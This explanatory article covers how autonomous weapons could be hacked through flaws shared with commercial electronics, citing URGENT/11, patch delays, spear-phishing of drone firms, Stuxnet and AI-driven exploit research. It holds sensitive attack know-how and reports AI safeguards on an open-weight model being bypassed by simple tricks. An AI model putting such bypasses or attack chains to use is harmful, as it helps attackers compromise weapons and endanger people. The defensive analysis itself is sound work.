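# Hacking autonomous weapons through flaws they share with everyday electronics

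## What is the worry about hacked autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense defines the term in nearly those words, and a group of government experts working under a United Nations weapons convention agreed on a similar definition in 2026. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) discusses both definitions and notes that the American one covers a lot of old hardware, including landmines, missile-interception systems and missiles that home in on radars. Most of the current argument is about newer machines, such as small armed drones that pick out a target with a camera and recognition software.

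Autonomous weapons depend on processors, operating systems, radios and software libraries, many of which are also used in phones, printers and hobby drones. The worry is that the weapons share the flaws of these components, so an attack as ordinary as a malicious email could give someone else control of a weapon. Matt Devost, who began his career in the 1990s breaking into Defense Department computers on the department's behalf to expose their weaknesses, made the general point in On the Media's *The Rise of AI-Powered Weapons*: "These technologies all run on systems that are vulnerable."

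The worry comes true only if four conditions hold at once. The weapon must contain a flaw that an outsider can find, which is easier when the flawed part is on general sale. The attacker needs a way to get data to that part. The attacker must then reach a function that matters, such as steering or the choice of target. Finally, nobody must notice in time to stop the weapon. A designer who rules out any one of these conditions prevents the worst case, though perhaps not the lesser ones.

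### An imagined drone

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, points out in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022) that open-source AI and lightweight onboard processors are enough to turn a photography drone into one. In a longer essay from the same year, Russell lists what any such weapon needs: a mobile platform, a way to perceive its surroundings, the ability to make tactical decisions, and a lethal payload. Suppose, for example, that an army has bought a four-rotor aircraft from a commercial manufacturer and that it carries a small explosive charge underneath.

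The drone's sensors are a camera, a satellite-navigation receiver, and the gyroscopes and accelerometers that measure tilt and motion. The motion readings go to the onboard flight computer, which keeps the drone stable and steers it by correcting the speed of each rotor many times a second. It needs no information about tanks or people to do this.

The mission computer does the rest of the onboard work, handling communications, the camera and the drone's tasks. It stores the map and the limits of the search area, runs the software that labels objects in the picture, compares those labels with the list of permitted targets, and sends the flight computer a destination. It is much more complicated than the flight computer and much more like an ordinary computer.

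A radio links the drone to its ground station, the computers and radios people use to plan, command and monitor an uncrewed vehicle. In this example, the ground station is a ruggedised laptop with an antenna. The crew use it to load the mission before a flight. During the flight, it can show them the drone's position and pictures, although an autonomous drone can continue without any radio contact. An update server at the manufacturer or in a depot holds new versions of the drone's programs and firmware, the software stored in a device that runs its hardware. The crew's laptop downloads these versions and installs them on the drone.

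The last components are the warhead and its safe-and-arm device, which keeps the warhead from detonating until set physical conditions are met, typically the jolt of launch and a minimum distance or time in flight. The device protects the crew who handle the weapon, but it cannot check whether the target is the right one.

Most of the drone's computing sits some distance from the explosive, and much of it isn't on the aircraft. An attacker could start at any part that accepts data and work inwards. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes how researchers did this to a Jeep Cherokee in 2015. They remotely reached one internet-connected component, crossed from it to the internal network that joins the car's control units, and could then shut off the engine and control the brakes. In the drone, the equivalent route would go from the radio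 to the mission computer and then to the flight computer. Whether the last step is possible depends on how the designers connected the two computers.

### The vocabulary of an attack

A vulnerability is a weakness in hardware, software or procedure that an attacker could use. Suppose the drone's mission computer contains a programming error, so that a malformed map file makes it run instructions hidden in the file. The error is the vulnerability, and the file is an exploit, which is a technique or program that makes use of a vulnerability. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper by Vignard for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes a "robust and growing" trade in exploits. The most prized, called zero-day exploits, use vulnerabilities that the developers don't yet know about.

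Procedures count too. A ground-station laptop with a password that the whole unit shares is vulnerable even if its programs are perfect.

Once developers learn of a vulnerability, they can issue a patch, a software change that removes it. Developers of commercial components usually announce their patches in public, and GAO observes that attackers can use these announcements as a roadmap to every machine whose owner has not yet installed the fix. In March 2017, a patch came out for a common web application. The credit agency Equifax had still not applied it in mid-May, and intruders used the flaw to reach the personal data of more than 145 million people. The imagined drone may be in storage, where it can't be patched until someone plugs it in, so it could stay vulnerable for longer than a phone that updates itself overnight.

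A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could put data in or take data out. For the drone, it includes the radio, the navigation receiver, the camera, the maintenance socket, the laptop and the update server. The Pentagon's testing office, which GAO cites, treats any exchange of information as a potential access point. By that standard, each useful feature adds risk. For example, letting a drone receive new maps in flight also gives an attacker another possible way to send it a bad one.

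The obvious remedy is an air gap, which means keeping the system disconnected from outside networks. This helps because a remote attacker can no longer simply connect to it. But people still have to carry maps and patches to the system on physical media, and GAO gives USB devices and compact discs as examples of how an attack might reach a weapon that is never connected to the internet.

### What an attacker could achieve

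A system is compromised when an attacker manages to read, disable, misdirect or control it. For a weapon, these are four different outcomes, though people tend to use the word "hacked" for all of them.

The mildest worry is that an enemy spies on the weapon. An attacker might copy the drone's video, position or target list. The recognition software may be worth more than any of these. Russell told a House of Lords committee that there would be "extreme value" in getting hold of it, because an enemy could then work out how to disguise its tanks and what to paint on a decoy (UK Parliament, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023).

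An attacker could also disable the weapon. A drone might fail to start, fall out of the sky, or fly its whole route without recognising a target. The last failure is the hardest to spot because it looks much like an uneventful patrol.

Misdirection is worse. The drone works as designed but goes to the wrong place or attacks the wrong thing, perhaps because someone has altered a boundary on its map. It might harm civilians or no one at all.

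In the extreme case, the attacker turns the weapon on its owners. P. W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, called this "ultimate co-option" in a talk covered by Vice's *When the Killer Robots Arrive, They'll Get Hacked*. He gave the example of recoding all American systems as Chinese ones.

Security engineers classify the same attacks differently, by whether they breach confidentiality (who can read the information), availability (whether the system works when its owner needs it) or integrity (whether anyone has tampered with the information). Spying breaches the first and disabling the second. Misdirection and co-option both breach integrity, but they differ in how much the attacker must know and control. One well-placed error can make a drone fail, but to make it hunt its own side, an attacker must understand how its software represents friend and foe, and the drone must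 then be launched. The safe-and-arm device gives only partial protection here. It should stop a tampered drone from exploding in its crate, but if the crew launch that drone normally on a mission that someone else has altered, the launch and flight will meet every physical condition for arming.

One compromise can also lead to another. GAO notes that an attacker with full access to a system may wait for a good moment before doing anything visible, so a drone that leaks its position in peacetime may fail in the first week of a war.

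Hacking differs from jamming and spoofing, two older ways of interfering with a weapon. Jamming blocks a signal, usually by drowning it in radio noise. Spoofing sends a false one, such as a counterfeit satellite-navigation signal that makes a receiver miscalculate its position. Neither requires a programming error or gives the attacker access to the weapon's computer, and a jammed drone normally recovers when the noise stops. People use the terms loosely, however. Singer's example of a simple "hack" was changing the GPS location of a drone, which sounds like spoofing. Hacking and spoofing can also overlap. If a drone follows a forged order because its designers left out any check on who sent it, the attacker has both spoofed a message and exploited a vulnerability.

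The distinction between jamming and hacking matters because the defence against jamming is often more autonomy. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, explains why in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). A military can defeat a remotely piloted drone by blocking its signals, but this doesn't work on a drone that needs none. Armies under heavy jamming therefore have good reason to hand more of the work to onboard computers. However, operating without radio signals doesn't protect a drone from a corrupted file loaded before take-off.

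### Where the worry came from

Warnings about computerised weapons long predate today's drones. GAO's list of them begins in 1991, when the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, wrote that a society with computers embedded in its physical processes was becoming more vulnerable to bad design, accidents and attacks. In 1996, GAO itself reported that attackers had seized control of entire defence systems, many of which supported critical functions such as weapons.

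The argument that weapons share flaws with everyday electronics came a little later. In 2004 GAO warned that a military network based on internet protocols would expose the Defense Department to the same vulnerabilities as every other internet user. In 2007 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, worried about globally sourced technology of "dramatically varying quality". By 2013 the board regarded any device with a processor, storage or software as a potential point of attack, and it listed U.S. weapons among the potential targets.

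The department was slow to act on this. It focused on protecting its networks and, until shortly before the 2018 report, did not prioritize cybersecurity when buying weapons. That report was GAO's first specifically on the cybersecurity of weapons purchases. The department was then planning to spend about $1.66 trillion on its portfolio of major weapons, and the report drew on tests in which hired attackers had taken control of some of them.

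None of those warnings was specifically about autonomous weapons. Singer made that connection in his talk in early 2015. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) covers the subject more fully and lists hacking among the ways large numbers of such weapons might turn on friendly forces. Scharre had helped to establish the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons* (Markoff, 2016) noted in the New York Times, and he was not a campaigner against them. At the end of 2016, the states that discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva noted that the risks from cyber operations deserved further consideration. Vignard's 2017 paper on the subject includes a scenario in which an enemy subverts a weapon to attack civilians or the people who deployed it.

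Russell's name comes up often in this debate, but the version of the worry involving an email and everyday electronics does not seem to be his. His 2022 essay gives "cyber-infiltration" one sentence in a list of commonly raised objections, and adds that military planners already take it seriously. His main argument is that autonomous weapons will become cheap weapons of mass destruction. He came closer in his evidence to the Lords, where he said that most software falls short of the standard a weapon needs and that developers constantly introduce errors and correct them in near-daily updates. He did not mention emails there, or flaws that weapons share with household devices.

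Two other sources come closest to the everyday version of the worry. Vignard treats every commercially developed component of an autonomous weapon as a potential vulnerability, whether the flaw is deliberate or accidental. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems* (2021) makes the broader claim that military software is open to the same cyberattacks as commercial software, but it does not single out autonomous weapons. The 2018 GAO audit gives the email as a textbook way around a firewall, in which an attacker hides malicious software in a message and waits for someone to open it. On the next page, GAO adds that weapons also rely on firewalls, and on commercial and open-source software that brings its own vulnerabilities. GAO was describing computers in general and then weapons in general, so applying the email example to an autonomous weapon takes a further inference, which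 depends on what is inside the weapon and what its operators connect to it.

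## Why would a weapon share flaws with everyday devices?

Weapon makers buy commercial parts because making their own is slow and expensive. A new processor takes years to design, and a phone company spreads the cost over hundreds of millions of phones. An army that wants ten thousand drones has far fewer units to spread it over. By the time the army's chip was ready, it would probably be slower than the chips in phones then on sale.

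The same reasoning applies to software. GAO found in 2018 that the amount of software in American weapons was growing exponentially, and that computers enabled nearly every function, from maintaining the oxygen supply in an aircraft to intercepting missiles. Few contractors could afford to write all of that software from scratch. Standard parts also help systems from different suppliers exchange information. American policy had favoured buying commercial products since 1994, when the defense secretary, William Perry, told the armed services to prefer commercial standards to military ones.

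### Where the sharing happens

The imagined drone from the previous section could share parts with civilian products at almost every level of its computing, starting with the chips and circuit boards. Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, name two popular choices for custom-made drones: the Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer that hobbyists and schools use, and Pixhawk, a family of flight-control boards. Even chips can have flaws. The software company Wind River gives the example of Spectre and Meltdown, which went undetected for a decade in millions of processors from dozens of manufacturers.

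The operating system runs on the chips and divides processor time and memory among the other programs. The mission computer might well use Linux, the free system that also runs most web servers and, in modified form, Android phones. The network code, which is part of the operating system or runs alongside it, assembles and reads the messages that pass between machines.

PX4 and ArduPilot are free autopilot programs that turn a board such as a Pixhawk into a flight computer, and anyone may copy and modify them. Free software is also available for the ground station, including QGroundControl and Mission Planner. Many robots also use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free toolkit that carries data between sensors, planning software and motors. Rout and Kumar cite research showing that outsiders could feed unauthorised data into a ROS system, read its data or stop it from working.

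The recognition software is the newest layer. An arms company may train its own model to recognise tanks, but it will usually run that model on free libraries such as PyTorch and OpenCV, which decode the camera's pictures and do the arithmetic. An attacker could exploit an ordinary programming error in one of these libraries without knowing anything about how the model recognises a tank.

There is good evidence that at least one weapon shares components with everyday electronics. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the inside of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that the agency says can search for and select targets on its own. Its main computer was a Chinese-made unit built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module that Nvidia sells to makers of robots and smart cameras. The module's standard software is a version of Linux. The teardown doesn't show that the drone contained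 an exploitable flaw, or that anyone could have reached one in flight.

### How one error ends up in many products

A library is ready-made code that programmers include in their own programs. Suppose a library reads messages from a network and sets aside enough memory for 100 characters, but its author forgot to check the length of each message. If a 300-character message arrives, the extra characters overwrite whatever the program was keeping in the neighbouring memory.

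Programmers call this a buffer overflow. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the software vulnerabilities of drones and describes two possible results. The program may crash, or an attacker who chooses the surplus data carefully may get the machine to run their own instructions. The second result is much harder to achieve and much more useful to the attacker.

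If fifty manufacturers build the same flawed software library into their firmware, all fifty products contain the flaw. An exploit for one may need adjusting before it works on another, because the products arrange their memory differently, but the attacker already knows where to look. A single flaw could also affect a whole fleet of identical weapons at once, because they all run the same firmware.

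A fix has to pass through the same chain. The library's author corrects the error, the operating-system company adopts the new version, the device manufacturer rebuilds and tests its firmware, and the owner installs it. If anyone along the way has gone out of business, or doesn't know that the product contains the library, the fix goes no further. Such ignorance is common. Pentagon officials told GAO that the offices in charge of weapons might not know which industrial control systems (the small computers that run equipment such as a ship's engines) those weapons contained.

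Products can share a weakness even when their code is correct. GAO's auditors read test reports on several weapons whose builders had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default passwords, which the testers looked up on the internet.

### URGENT/11

The best-documented case of a shared flaw involves VxWorks, an operating system that Wind River sells to makers of devices that must respond within a guaranteed time. It dates from 1987 and runs on more than two billion devices, including printers, lift controllers, hospital monitors, aircraft and spacecraft. It also ran on an uncrewed Boeing test helicopter.

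The security company Armis (2019) reported 11 vulnerabilities in VxWorks and named them URGENT/11. All were in IPnet, the part of VxWorks that handles internet messages. Six could let a remote attacker run code on the device without anyone clicking on anything. The other five could interrupt its communications, leak information or disrupt its network settings. Except for special editions for safety-critical equipment, every version from the previous 13 years had at least one of the six.

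Armis put the number of affected devices at more than 200 million. Wind River replied that the figure was unconfirmed and that it believed the real one was lower, according to Electronic Specifier's *Urgent/11 further boosts VxWorks security*. It said the flaws affected a small share of its customers and were mainly in modems, routers and printers, with some in industrial and medical devices. The two companies had opposite interests in the number, since Armis sells protection for connected devices and Wind River sells VxWorks.

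They agreed that the worst flaws were serious. CISA's *Wind River VxWorks (Update A)* (2019), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, scored the most severe flaws 9.8 out of 10 and said that exploiting the set took little skill. It also said that for several of the six critical flaws, including the highest-scoring ones, the most likely result was a crash, although a takeover was possible. A crash could make a drone fall out of the sky, while a takeover could let an enemy steer it. Armis showed that takeovers were practical by taking over a firewall, a Xerox printer and a hospital patient monitor.

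Before URGENT/11, public records listed only 13 vulnerabilities in VxWorks's 32-year history. Armis attributed the low number to a lack of attention, since the source code was secret and few researchers study operating systems that consumers never see. Wind River's explanation was that flaws are hard to find in large programs that many people have written over many years.

In October 2019 Armis reported that URGENT/11 also affected devices running six operating systems other than VxWorks. Wind River had acquired IPnet in 2006 by buying Interpeak, which had already licensed it to other makers of operating systems. At least three of the 11 flaws were in the code when Wind River acquired it. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, warned hospitals that the affected products included an infusion pump, an anaesthesia machine and an imaging system. It explained that some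 manufacturers still had the right to use IPnet even though its original vendor might no longer support it. The agency knew of no patients harmed by the flaws.

Wind River patched the flaws fairly quickly. According to TechTarget's *URGENT/11 VxWorks vulnerabilities affect millions of devices*, it learned of them in March 2019, had its first patches in May and told customers in June. In late July neither company knew of any attack. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) noted that software to exploit the flaws was publicly available by the start of October. Device owners were much slower. In December 2020, about a year and a half after the patches came out, Armis estimated that 97% of the affected industrial devices were still unpatched.

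None of this proves that any weapon had the URGENT/11 flaws. Most of the manufacturers on Armis's partial list are civilian, such as Siemens, Philips and Xerox. Abaco Systems, also on the list, makes rugged computers for military vehicles and aircraft, but the list doesn't show where those computers went. Armis and Wind River also said that the flaws did not affect the editions of VxWorks designed for safety certification, which are the most likely choice for flight-critical equipment. However, CISA warned that one line of an aviation edition, VxWorks 653, might be affected. A weapon running a certified edition would probably not have had the flaws, though the printers and routers at its base might have.

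### Closer to autonomous weapons

Drones and robots have had similar problems. In June 2025, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities listed a buffer overflow in the code that an older release of PX4 uses to handle one type of incoming message. A manufacturer that had copied that release into a product would have copied the error too.

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a more serious set of flaws in two models of robot dog and two humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree. All four had a Bluetooth feature for setting up Wi-Fi that relied on the same built-in encryption keys in every unit. Somebody within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then do the same to others nearby. Unitree's robots are civilian products, so this is evidence about the sort of platform someone might arm, and about how quickly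 an attack can spread when every unit is the same.

### Why weapons stay vulnerable for longer

Weapon programmes have better reasons for leaving flaws unpatched than the neglect that often leaves printers unpatched. A large weapon consists of many systems that depend on one another, so a change to one can upset the rest. GAO notes that a faulty patch for an email system is an inconvenience, whereas one for an aircraft or missile could be catastrophic. Officials in one programme said that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Some weapons must also return to particular locations to receive new software, which adds further delay.

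GAO accepts that there are valid reasons to delay or skip a patch. Some weapons therefore operate, possibly for long periods, with vulnerabilities that their owners know about. Other delays are less justified. In one test, the hired attackers took control of a weapon through flaws found in an earlier test. The programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws found earlier, and officials blamed a contractor's error.

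The Pentagon came to weapon cybersecurity so late that it probably owns a whole generation of older systems designed with little thought for security. Protecting these systems now costs more than building in the protection from the start would have. Connecting a newer, safer weapon to one of them can also put the newer weapon at risk.

A cheap drone should be easier to patch than a fighter aircraft. It has fewer parts, its owners can risk losing one in a test, and the crew can connect it to a laptop. But small drones may sit unpatched in crates for months, and their manufacturers have less money for testing. GAO's findings come from large American programmes, so they are little help in judging which effect is stronger.

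While the owner tests the published patch, attackers can use it as the roadmap GAO described. They can compare the program before and after the change to see which lines the developer corrected, then work out what was wrong. This used to take considerable skill and time, which gave some protection to owners who were slow to install patches.

### How AI changes the race

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested how much of that protection remains. With colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, they gave the Chinese model GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, using about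 $1,000 of computing for each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

The setting was realistic in most respects, although the researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments. The published corrections also weren't enough to attack the most recent versions. For those, the model needed a second, unpublished vulnerability, which Mozilla has since repaired. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome browser failed after the researchers spent about $100,000 more. Even so, the speed is a problem for weapon programmes. If an attacker can go from patch to exploit in two days, a 21-day deadline is already too long, and months of testing are far worse.

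Keeping source code secret offers less protection than it once did. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* describes a test of its model Claude Mythos Preview on 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The model produced eight complete attacks, each of which gave an account with few privileges full control of the machine. Arms companies often keep their code secret too, but an enemy who captures a drone can copy the finished program from it and try the same approach.

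AI also finds flaws that no patch has yet revealed. Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found more than 500 unknown vulnerabilities in well-tested open-source software. In two weeks of work with Mozilla, Claude found another 22 in Firefox, 14 of which Mozilla rated highly severe. By April, Mozilla had access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in a single month, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and its engineers' improved methods for directing them and discarding false alarms.

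The result most relevant to drones comes from OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026), which describes an automated system that found, confirmed and wrote patches for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The run cost $1.2 million, or just under $1,300 per flaw. All were the kind that lets someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. An attacker couldn't get into a drone with such a flaw, but could use it to take full control after getting in through a smaller flaw in the radio or image software. Security engineers call this vulnerability chaining, and the Firefox attacks worked the same way.

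So far these tools have mostly served defenders, because the companies with the best models have restricted access to them. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The aim was to give defenders a head start, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. That head start has now ended with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese company that made GLM-5.3, but their point about weak safeguards fits the experience of Ament and colleagues, who met no refusals.

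The length of the head start matters a great deal for weapons. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with the closed models that reached the same level earlier, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the finding to October 16, 2026. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. If a restricted model finds a flaw in a drone's operating system on the day the model becomes available, the developers still need time to write a patch, and the weapon programme may need months to test and install it. Attackers could have a model of similar ability before the drone is patched. The defenders may have even less time, because a hostile government may have a strong unreleased model of its own.

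The people who check and fix reported flaws are also becoming a bottleneck. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. The volunteers who maintain many of these projects have limited time for such checking. Publishing fixes slowly and discreetly no longer works well either. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build exploits from the clues that projects leave in public while they prepare a fix. He wants projects to patch and release faster, which weapon programmes find difficult.

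### Would custom software be safer?

The usual argument for using shared software in weapons, rather than having armies write their own, is that more people examine and repair widely used code. A flaw in Linux affects thousands of companies with the skill to fix it, whereas a flaw in a missile's private operating system may interest only its contractor and the enemy.

URGENT/11 supports this reply to some extent. Armis said that years of scrutiny had made such basic flaws in network code "extinct" in most operating systems, and that they had survived in VxWorks because so few outsiders examined it. Bespoke military software would get even less attention. Its advantage is that a flaw in it affects only the weapons that use it, and an attacker can't practise on an everyday device such as a printer.

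However, the AI results show how much human reviewers had missed. Firefox is among the most closely examined programs in the world, yet one of the bugs Mozilla fixed in April was 20 years old. Wind River makes a similar point with Heartbleed, a flaw that went unnoticed for years in OpenSSL, the encryption software that much of the web relied on. Popular code gets more attention than private code, but until recently even popular code kept most of its flaws undetected.

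AI should strengthen the case for shared code over time, because a single expensive search for flaws can now help everyone who uses the same program. But a product benefits only if it is patched. If a weapon's designers copy a version of Linux and leave it unchanged for ten years, its enemies will learn from each new patch about another flaw that the weapon still has. Shared software is probably the safer choice for an army that can update its weapons within days, but GAO's programme officials were struggling to update theirs within months.

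## How could a malicious email reach a weapon?

A malicious email could reach a weapon through the people who write its software, plan its missions and install its updates. They often read email on a computer only a few steps away from the machine that loads files onto the weapon. Frequent patching creates more opportunities for infection, since an army that updates its drones every week is also copying new files to them that often.

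The attack on the imagined drone might start when an engineer at the manufacturer opens an email attachment and unknowingly runs a malicious program. From the engineer's computer, the attacker can search the office network for passwords and for a way to reach the update server or a laptop that technicians take to the depot. An attacker in the army's network would instead look for the system staff use to plan missions. The attacker alters a file on one of these machines. Some days later, the crew load the file as usual, and the drone uses it.

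The best-documented cases each cover only some of the links in this chain, and none of them ended with an outsider controlling a weapon.

### The employee's computer

Security specialists call deceptive messages phishing. The kind that would worry an arms company is spear phishing, which Mraz's report for UNIDIR, *Securing Cyberspace for Peace* (2026), defines as highly targeted and personalised.

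Drone makers have already faced a similar attack. From late March 2025, hackers targeted three European defence firms in turn with fake offers of well-paid jobs. ESET's *North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to Lazarus, a hacking group aligned with North Korea. In such campaigns, the target usually receives a job description and a doctored PDF reader to open it with. Running the reader also starts a hidden program, which in these attacks gave the hackers full control of the computer.

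This trick can work on a fully patched machine, because the employee starts the malicious program. According to ESET, a Slovak security company, the hackers hid their code inside altered copies of open-source programs, including a PDF reader and add-ons for a popular text editor.

At least two of the three firms work on drones. One makes critical components, and another reportedly designs drone software. ESET found that one of the firms helps to produce at least two models now flying in Ukraine. The hackers probably wanted designs and manufacturing know-how, and one of their files had "Drone" in its internal name. They reached company computers, but ESET doesn't mention any altered products or affected drones. However, anyone who steals a drone's design can study it for flaws.

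ESET puts the break-in down to social engineering, which means tricking people instead of machines, and does not tie it to email in particular. A message on a job site would have worked just as well, so a mail filter is only a partial defence. A stronger one is to let office computers run only approved programs, in which case the doctored reader never starts. The approved list has to cover the components that a program loads as well as the program itself, since these hackers hid code in such components. Companies can also give staff a separate machine for opening files from strangers. (If an AI assistant reads the mail, a message might mislead the assistant without any malicious program, which is a different problem.)

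It is hard to know how well arms companies do all this. GAO called the people who operate weapons a significant source of vulnerability, but its 2018 audit did not look in depth at security at contractors' facilities.

### The office network

One infected computer is rarely enough, because the engineer who opened the attachment probably can't publish drone software alone. The attacker also needs to reach other machines and gain administrator privileges. To prevent this, a company can divide its network into zones, give administrators separate accounts and workstations, and employ people to watch for unusual activity.

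Until recently, getting through a well-run network took skilled people a lot of time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on December 1, 2026, reports how two OpenAI models did it without human help. Zero Energy is a simulated network for an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research sections are administered separately, and its builders followed many standard defensive practices. Unlike in earlier tests, they did not deliberately leave a way in.

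The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to AISI, as recently as April the best result on an easier network with a planted weakness was 3 successes in 10 attempts, by Claude Mythos Preview.

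Several conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking in public versions. Zorz (2026) adds in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network's computers had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond to an intrusion. One Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A router error also gave the models better starting access than the institute intended. They could disguise their traffic as internal and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

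The extra access matters less for the email route, because a successful email also puts the attacker inside the network, usually with the employee's own login. The models had no login, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that they effectively began from a position of "assumed compromise". The absence of defenders is a bigger limitation. An alert security team would have a good chance of noticing something during fifteen hours of experiments, and the test can't show whether the models would have escaped attention. Zero Energy was also small and had no real users, which removed some ways in and some of the clutter an attacker has to search through.

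The test did not include a weapon, update server or maintenance laptop. But it shows that arms companies can no longer assume their office networks are hard enough to break into to protect the systems beyond them. A hostile government could always afford a skilled team to attack a major contractor, and at $168 per attempt it can also afford to target every small firm that makes a drone's antenna or writes its camera software.

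Attacks outside the laboratory have been less inventive so far. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but none that exploited new weaknesses. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. An arms company can probably do both for its mail server, even if patching a missile takes months.

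### Across the gap

The systems that load a weapon should be separate from the office network, and often are, but then somebody has to carry files between the two.

That is how a malicious program got onto ground systems at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where American pilots remotely flew armed Predator and Reaper drones over distant war zones. In September 2011, the Air Force found the program on portable hard drives it had approved for moving information between systems. The infected computers were stand-alone machines, according to the Air Force statement in Dark Reading's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011).

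The first public account was more alarming. Wired, citing sources at the base, reported that a program that recorded pilots' keystrokes had infected the drones' "cockpits" and resisted removal. The Air Force replied that the program stole login details and did not record keystrokes. SecurityWeek adds that it was not designed to transmit data or video. The Air Force told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the infected machines were part of the ground control system but separate from the flight controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Force says drone computer virus poses ‘no threat’* (2011) quotes a spokesperson as saying that control of the aircraft "was never in question".

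The Air Force and Wired also disagreed about who noticed the program. The Air Force said its cyber unit detected it on September 15 and told the base. As the law professor Rozenshtein summarised at the time, Wired reported that technicians at Creech had struggled with it for two weeks without telling the Air Force's network administrators, and that senior cybersecurity officials learned of it from the first Wired article. Wired relied on unnamed sources, and the Air Force had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, so it is hard to tell which account is right.

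A type of program that the Air Force said it routinely found on computer networks had spread to stand-alone machines that supported armed drones, apparently without anyone targeting them. The case shows that an air gap gives little protection when people carry unchecked drives across it. It doesn't show that the program came from an email or that an outsider could have steered an aircraft.

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, was designed to cross an air gap and sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It spread partly on USB sticks, using a zero-day flaw in Windows, which people also used at home. When it found a computer running Siemens software for programming industrial controllers, it could alter the instructions sent to the controllers. At Natanz, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings.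 The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

The security company Symantec traced the early infections it studied to five organisations in Iran. The attackers may have expected that one of these organisations dealt with the plant, and that an employee or contractor would carry the program inside. Much like a drone crew's laptop, the programming computer at Natanz was an ordinary machine with permission to change specialised equipment.

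Stuxnet is the strongest evidence that software can spread from ordinary computers to isolated equipment and physically damage it. But it damaged factory equipment rather than a weapon, and email is not known to have played any part. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, also needed precise knowledge of the plant. The program reached roughly 100,000 computers around the world, but nearly all of them had no suitable controllers attached, so it did no physical damage there.

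Both cases call for tighter control over what crosses the gap. An army can require every drive to pass through a checking station that accepts only a few expected file types. It can also use write-once discs, which carry files in but can't bring anything back out. Stuxnet also suggests checking a machine's behaviour with sensors that its own computer can't alter.

### The planning system and the update server

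Armies connect some of these systems to networks because isolation would make them useless. Ukraine's Delta platform, for example, combines information from drones, satellites and surveillance cameras into a live map of the battlefield. In 2022 Kyiv accused Russian hackers of targeting it with malware designed to steal information. Ukrainian officials said they had stopped the operation while the hackers were still preparing it, though attacks on Delta continued, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*.

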